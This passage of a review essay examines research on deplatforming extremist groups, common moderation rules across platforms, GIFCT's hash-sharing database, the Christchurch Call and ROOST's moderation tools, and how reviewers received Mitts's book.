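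The bans affected people who stayed on Twitter differently. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a survey around the 2020 election. They judged each account's political leaning from the news sites it linked to. Users became more ideologically extreme immediately after the bans, by an amount comparable to moving from the *Washington Post* to the more left-wing *HuffPost*, then drifted back toward the centre over the following year. Similar Reddit users showed neither pattern, which suggests that something specific to Twitter was responsible.

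Conservatives were more likely to have stopped using Twitter by the end of the study, which could explain part of the drift. The study also measures political leaning, not hatred. Still, the initial reaction did not last, and anyone who stopped collecting data after a few weeks would have concluded that the bans only made things worse.

### The followers of banned groups

When a platform bans a group's leaders, most of its followers keep their accounts. They may be angry about the ban, but they also stop seeing the group's posts in their feeds. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied which effect was stronger on Facebook. Both worked for Meta, so they had unusually detailed data but were evaluating their employer's policy.

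On six occasions, Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Thomas and Wahedi followed 26,359 people who had recently seen or engaged with the removed members' posts. Because the removals happened at different times, they could compare an audience that had just lost its leaders with audiences that had not yet lost theirs. They say the timing depended on how quickly investigators gathered evidence, not on what the audience was doing. This is a stronger argument than Mitts can make for suspensions that followed national events, although six removals is still a small number.

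After the removals, people saw on average nearly half a hateful item fewer per day than the usual 4.9 or so. The drop remained when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members, so deleting those posts doesn't fully explain it. The amount of hateful content people produced also fell slightly. The quarter of the audience who had viewed the most posts from the group initially saw and produced more hateful content, but within two months they too were engaging with it less.

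This gives some support to the backlash Mitts describes, but only among a committed minority and for a short period. The two studies may be compatible, because her 745 Gab users probably resemble the most engaged quarter of the Facebook audience more than the rest of it, and her estimated effect also weakens over 90 days. But Thomas and Wahedi could only see Facebook. If the angriest followers moved their activity to Telegram or Gab, the shift would look like a recovery in Facebook's data.

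Twitter's removal of the Proud Boys had a more mixed result. On 10 August 2018, Twitter deleted 133 accounts linked to the group. The study of far-right followers mentioned earlier analysed over 12 million tweets by 9,728 active followers and compared the year after the ban with what earlier trends would have predicted.

Hashtags associated with the Proud Boys made up a smaller share of all the hashtags followers used, and followers retweeted each other less. They retweeted outsiders more, often on subjects such as support for Trump and criticism of the media. Neither the share of their tweets containing hateful language nor the share containing the group's slogans and other signs of belonging changed significantly. The ban seems to have disrupted the network without changing how its members spoke or felt about the group.

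That is evidence against a general backlash, but it has two large gaps. The researchers left out 16,289 followers whose accounts were private or later suspended by Twitter, probably including some of the most extreme. They also had no data from other platforms. The Proud Boys' founder resigned as leader that November, after police had arrested several members over street violence, so followers had reasons besides the ban to drift apart.

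Differences between communities may explain some of the disagreement among these studies. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, conclude that bans are less effective against communities built around conspiracy theories. Members of these communities already expect powerful institutions to silence them, and a ban appears to prove them right. Many of the suspensions in Mitts's data came from the QAnon purge, so the reaction she found may be unusually strong.

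### Smaller audiences and offline harm

A ban can make a group's remaining supporters more hateful and still badly damage the group, because it also cuts the number of people the group can reach. Britain First, a British far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook when the platform banned it in March 2018. It then gained only about 12,000 followers on Gab, according to research that Buntain and colleagues cite. To recruit as many people on Gab as on Facebook, the group would have to recruit its followers at about 150 times the rate. No study here finds an increase in hate close to that size.

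This comparison overstates how much of its audience Britain First lost, since the group also moved to Telegram and many of its Facebook followers had probably never paid it much attention. But Buntain and colleagues also describe research which found that channels removed from YouTube generally reached far fewer people when they reopened on BitChute, a lightly moderated video site. Mitts accepts this point, writing in her article with Snyder that bans may radicalise a militant core while reducing how often casual users come across extremist material.

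Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on offline harm, which these studies do not measure. A few radicalised people can commit serious violence, so a smaller audience does not guarantee fewer attacks. The man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 was an active Gab user, and Just Security's *Statement for the Record* (2023) describes Gab as a key step toward the Capitol attack for some participants, though it also cautions against considering Gab in isolation from the wider media that led people there. Mitts's book describes a Twitter user who was moderated and later turned up at the Capitol, but Kirkus Reviews finds the connection indirect.

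We cannot tell from such cases whether a ban made violence more likely, because we do not know what the same people would have done if they had kept their accounts. Leaving extremists on large platforms is also risky. According to Buntain and colleagues, people planned the rally of 6 January and the march on the Capitol openly on Twitter and Facebook, before the mass bans began. A better study would follow everyone a platform suspends, including those who never join an alternative site, and compare their later involvement in violence with that of similar people who kept their accounts.

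## Would common rules across platforms work, and how did reviewers judge the book?

If extremist groups survive because platforms enforce different rules, the obvious remedy is common rules. Mitts devotes a 20-page chapter to this idea, convergence, and finds that it partly works. When several platforms align on stricter rules, they ban extremist organisations more often and the organisations find it harder to keep official accounts, according to Olaizola Rosenblat. But accounts with no formal tie to an organisation still spread its content.

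The reviews describe this second finding slightly differently. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that groups shift to unofficial accounts, while Featherman writes that moderation leaves the unofficial accounts largely unaffected. Suppose a group reaches 100 people through official accounts and 50 through unofficial ones, and convergence cuts the official audience to 20. If the unofficial audience stays at 50, the total falls from 150 to 70. If the group shifts its effort and the unofficial audience doubles, the total falls only to 120. Neither review gives figures to show which case is closer to the truth.

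In her TIME essay, Mitts writes that analyses of 60 platforms show that violent groups find fewer safe havens where policies have really converged. The common rules may not be the only cause. Platforms often tighten their policies together after an attack or after a government labels a group terrorist, and the same events bring arrests and frozen bank accounts, which may partly explain why a group loses its online presence. Comparing groups covered by new common rules with similar groups that were not covered would help show how much the rules contributed.

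Some evidence also suggests that moderation has more than a slight effect on unofficial accounts. ISD's *As platforms pull back moderation, Islamic State contents grows in reach* (2026) reports that engagement with Islamic State content rose as platforms cut their moderation teams, although the group had not changed how it evades moderation. Large platforms ban the Islamic State outright, so supporters presumably post most of this material. If the cuts caused the rise, moderation had been limiting engagement with those posts. However, engagement doesn't measure the number of accounts, and other things may have increased interest in the group.

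### The costs of convergence

According to Stabile, Mitts warns that convergence can give a handful of companies or governments too much control over what people may say online. He connects her warning to Danielle Citron's work on "censorship creep", in which rules for one narrow kind of content spread to others, and Evelyn Douek's work on "content cartels", in which large platforms decide together what to take down. Both legal scholars criticise platforms for removing content without enough transparency or accountability.

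Wrongful removals also do more damage when platforms act together. Suppose a moderation system wrongly removes one lawful post in ten, and someone publishes the same post on five platforms. If the platforms err independently, all five copies disappear in one case in 100,000, but if they rely on a single shared decision, this happens in one case in ten. The average number of wrongly removed copies is the same, but a wrong shared decision leaves the author nowhere else to publish. According to Featherman, Mitts notes that such errors happen more often to historically marginalised groups. These groups would therefore suffer more of this harm.

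Her other worry is that governments can use a domestic terrorism label to suppress dissent. Stabile thinks this risk was already growing in the United States when he reviewed the book. In February 2025 the US government designated several drug cartels as terrorist organisations, and Canada followed under American pressure. Senior US officials had also signalled that they would give less priority to white supremacist violence, and had threatened to use counter-terrorism tools against civil rights activists and supposed supporters of "Antifa". Platforms rely heavily on government lists to decide who counts as a terrorist, so the more closely they align their rules with each other, the more speech a single change to such a list can affect.

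### The industry forum and its database

Technology companies already coordinate through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation that Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter founded in 2017. Fink and Saltman (2025), two of its directors, tell its history in *Fighting Terror with Tech*. Governments, the EU and the UN had been calling companies to meetings about Islamic State propaganda, and the companies' representatives began comparing notes in the hallways. They saw that a recruiter might approach someone on a large open platform and then quickly move the conversation to a smaller one. The industry therefore knew about this division of labour between platforms well before Mitts wrote about it.

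GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes, short codes that a program computes from files to identify them. When a member company finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to the database. Other members can then check their users' uploads for matches without the companies having to share the video itself. Each company applies its own policies to a match and can leave the video up if those policies permit it. The database therefore helps platforms detect the same content but does not commit them to the same rules.

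At first the database covered only groups and individuals on a UN Security Council sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, so it left out white supremacist material. This may partly explain why, as the NYU Center for Business and Human Rights found, platforms have policed jihadists more strictly than domestic extremists.

The attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 changed the criteria. The attacker killed 51 people and streamed the murders live on Facebook. According to Fink and Saltman, Facebook removed about 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 went up before Facebook removed them. GIFCT allowed its members to add hashes of the attacker's material although he was on no UN list. Within 48 hours the database held hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video, because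 people had edited it in so many ways that a single hash could not match every copy.

GIFCT has since turned this improvised response into a standing procedure for attacks with an online element, such as a livestream or a manifesto. Members alert each other and share hashes while the material is still spreading. Stabile thinks Mitts's focus on text leads her to undersell this kind of cooperation, which he considers a marked improvement on the late 2010s. He doesn't measure how many views the procedure prevents, but his argument is plausible because, unlike with everyday propaganda, the companies are looking for one specific piece of content, almost nobody defends it, and a few hours make a big difference.

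GIFCT is activating the procedure more often, with seven activations in 2024, according to its *Our Impact in 2024*, and 14 in 2025. Its *News & Updates* lists six between 14 September and 21 October 2026, more than four times the average rate for 2025, for events in Croatia, the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. However, GIFCT revised the procedure in September 2025, so some of the increase may come from how it now classifies events rather than from a rise in attacks.

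### Who joins, and who stays out

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven joined that year, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. X left, saying it wanted to focus on internal trust-and-safety work. Under Mitts's theory, X's departure could matter more than several of the arrivals, because a very large platform with loose enforcement is the most attractive kind of haven.

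The membership criteria also limit what GIFCT can do about small havens. A company must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, handle reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to human rights. It must also take an interest in technical tools and in supporting civil society groups. GIFCT helps applicants meet these conditions, and in 2025 three platforms published their first transparency reports with its help. This is useful for a small company that wants to moderate but doesn't know how. A site such as Gab, which attracts users because it removes so little, has no obvious reason to apply.

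Platforms can also moderate more strictly without joining GIFCT. Stabile points out that TamTam, a non-member, removed Terrorgram's channels, but one case can't show how often this happens.

Stabile worries more that GIFCT depends on the goodwill of its biggest members. If they cut their trust-and-safety staff, they may find less terrorist content and share fewer hashes, which would make the database less useful to the small platforms that rely on it. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because when he wrote, only YouTube reported how many hashes it contributed.

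The overall figures are ambiguous. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, to a database of about 2.4 million. That is less than half the roughly 270,000 a year they would have added at an even pace since December 2016, as Stabile's argument would predict. But the mid-2010s produced an exceptional volume of terrorist propaganda, so members may simply have had less new material to add in 2025. The yearly average is also uncertain because GIFCT may have deleted old entries.

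### The Christchurch Call and ROOST

Wang asked Mitts what could bring platforms closer together, and she named the Christchurch Call as a partial attempt. France and New Zealand launched the Call in May 2019, after that year's attack in Christchurch. It is a set of 25 commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* lists 56 governments and 19 online service providers as supporters as of May 2024. Many governments support the Call, but 19 companies is fewer than a third of the number of platforms in Mitts's data, and the commitments are voluntary.

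New Zealand stopped funding the Call in mid-2024 and handed it to a new foundation in Wellington. In *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, Wolbers (2024) argued that governments might influence moderation more by giving up their formal role. A body outside government may also be better able to address Mitts's worry about states that abuse terrorism labels, but the foundation has to raise its own money. GiveRadar's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* puts its annual revenue at about NZ$4 million. A US$1 million grant for supporting the Call's community was due to end in September 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *Special Projects* (2026).

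ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that gives platforms free moderation software. It launched in February 2025 with $28 million from foundations and technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Roblox. Mitts recommends it in both her essay and her interview. She is a member of Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, where ROOST began.

By late 2026 ROOST had two working products, Osprey and Coop. Osprey, which Discord originally built, lets a platform write rules for spotting abuse and investigate what those rules flag. According to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, it processes over 50 million events a day on platforms such as Bluesky. Coop gives human moderators a queue of content to review and can check that content against databases of hashes. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announced the tool's first full release in June 2026. The small team behind the app Kyodo uses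 it, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*.

ROOST has focused more on child safety than on extremism. It promoted Coop mainly as a child-safety tool, and in November 2026 it began studying how accurately software detects images of child sexual abuse. A platform can use the same software against terrorist content, but it still needs rules about extremism, a source of hashes and people to make decisions.

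More importantly, free tools help only platforms that lack the means to moderate. Mitts's theory is that small platforms are lenient because they have few staff and face little pressure. ROOST addresses the staffing problem by making moderation cheaper, but it does nothing about companies that are lenient because leniency brings in users. To judge how much ROOST and similar projects could achieve, we would need to know how many of the havens in Mitts's data are lenient for each reason.

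### What Mitts recommends

The book's conclusion recommends that platforms converge without restricting lawful speech, and that they make moderation more legitimate in users' eyes. Olaizola Rosenblat complains that these proposals take up just two paragraphs. Her complaint is fair, although the chapter on convergence also contains some advice. Featherman quotes a passage from that chapter in which Mitts wants governments to pressure platforms and wants civil society organisations to help platforms work together. He notes that Mitts sees convergence as potentially powerful but never fully commits to it.

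In her TIME essay, Mitts argues more specifically that platforms should align on the narrow class of content that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as explicit calls for violence. She says they should agree on detailed enforcement procedures as well as general principles, so that a group gains nothing by moving from one site to another. For everything else, she accepts that people will keep disagreeing about where to draw the line.

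This is a sensible way to limit the drawbacks of convergence, but the class of content is hard to keep narrow. In the essay, Mitts describes it as terrorist propaganda and hate speech that advocates violence, but a few paragraphs later she adds "hate-based harassment", which is much more disputed. Even calls for violence raise a problem for her condition about lawful speech, because American law protects much speech that advocates violence in general terms, as long as it isn't likely to cause imminent lawless action. Private companies may remove such posts, but common rules against them would restrict lawful speech.

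A narrow agreement would also leave out much of what the book describes. Groups already tone down what they post on large platforms, and the agreement would still allow those posts. Its main effect would be on smaller platforms, where groups publish their most violent material. The proposal therefore works only if those platforms take part, and they have the least reason to. EU law already requires all hosting companies to remove terrorist content when an authority orders it, which suggests that enforcement against reluctant companies matters more in the EU than another agreement on standards.

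Wang's interview focuses more on practical help. Mitts told her that perfect convergence is unrealistic, and called for more shared standards, more transparency and more support for small platforms that can't enforce their own rules. Mitts also wants to ensure that platforms use the tools they have, and to help individual users understand the problem.

### Would common rules deepen resentment?

Olaizola Rosenblat asks whether common rules would simply make anti-establishment audiences more resentful, and thinks Mitts doesn't fully answer this. Mitts's account of radicalisation partly supports the objection, because it starts with people who feel that a platform has censored them. But in that account extremist groups also need a place to recruit those people, and common rules should leave fewer such places. They could therefore anger more users while making those users harder for recruiters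 to find.

The balance may depend on how complete the convergence is. If nine out of ten platforms adopt the same strict rules, the people they ban all have a similar grievance and one obvious place to go, so the tenth platform gets a larger and angrier audience than it otherwise would. Partial convergence could therefore lead to more extremist recruitment than either full convergence or none. Mitts agrees that full convergence won't happen, so this possibility deserves more attention than the book, judging by its reviews, seems to give it.

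Her proposal to make moderation more legitimate partly addresses this problem, since users who accept the rules should resent them less. Kirkus Reviews says the book ends with the hope that such users will be "less vulnerable to extremism", but calls this unlikely. Olaizola Rosenblat calls the proposal "aspirational at best", because people disagree about what counts as extremism or harmful content.

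Both are probably right about committed extremists, who will not accept rules against themselves. But Mitts's mechanism also involves ordinary users who lose an account by mistake, and a platform can help them by explaining its decisions and correcting errors quickly on appeal. Companies could also let independent researchers examine the shared database. Stabile supports calls for more transparency about what such datasets contain and how platforms use them. None of this requires agreement on a definition of extremism, although Mitts would need evidence that fairer procedures reduce resentment.

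### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book's evidence and wanted more from its policy advice. Olaizola Rosenblat, in Lawfare, made the most detailed criticisms but described the faults as invitations for further research. She credited Mitts with moving the debate from metaphors such as "whack-a-mole" to measurable patterns. Stabile, in Tech Policy Press, found the case for spillover between platforms convincing and valued the comparison across many sites.

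Featherman reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books together with Saul's book on political language. He thought both were timely, particularly in showing that people with a grievance are the most susceptible to propaganda. He was less sure about Mitts's faith in cooperation between governments, companies and civil society, which he thought some readers might find too optimistic in such a politically divided time.

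Kirkus Reviews was the least impressed, criticising the book's "often labored academic prose" and calling it "repetitive and arid, but with points of interest for policymakers". Olaizola Rosenblat, however, thinks the thin recommendations make the book less useful to policymakers. They may have different needs in mind, since the book can help an official understand why a ban on one platform achieves less than hoped but doesn't set out what to do next. None of the four reviewers reanalysed Mitts's data, so their praise for the evidence is not an independent check of it.

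The book also won the Best Book Award of the American Political Science Association's section on information technology and politics, according to the distributor Ingram Academic. The prize is for books from the previous calendar year, and APSA's *Information Technology and Politics Section Award Recipients* lists a different winner for 2025, so Mitts must have won in 2026. She now sits on the committee for the 2027 award.

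The association had already held a panel at its 2025 annual meeting, where Mitts discussed the book with Brendan Nyhan, Alexandra Siegel, Joshua Tucker and Carly Wayne, whose specialities include misinformation, social media and political violence. According to APSA's *Author Meets Critics*, the subjects for discussion included the side effects of current moderation strategies and how governments and companies can balance free speech, censorship and security.
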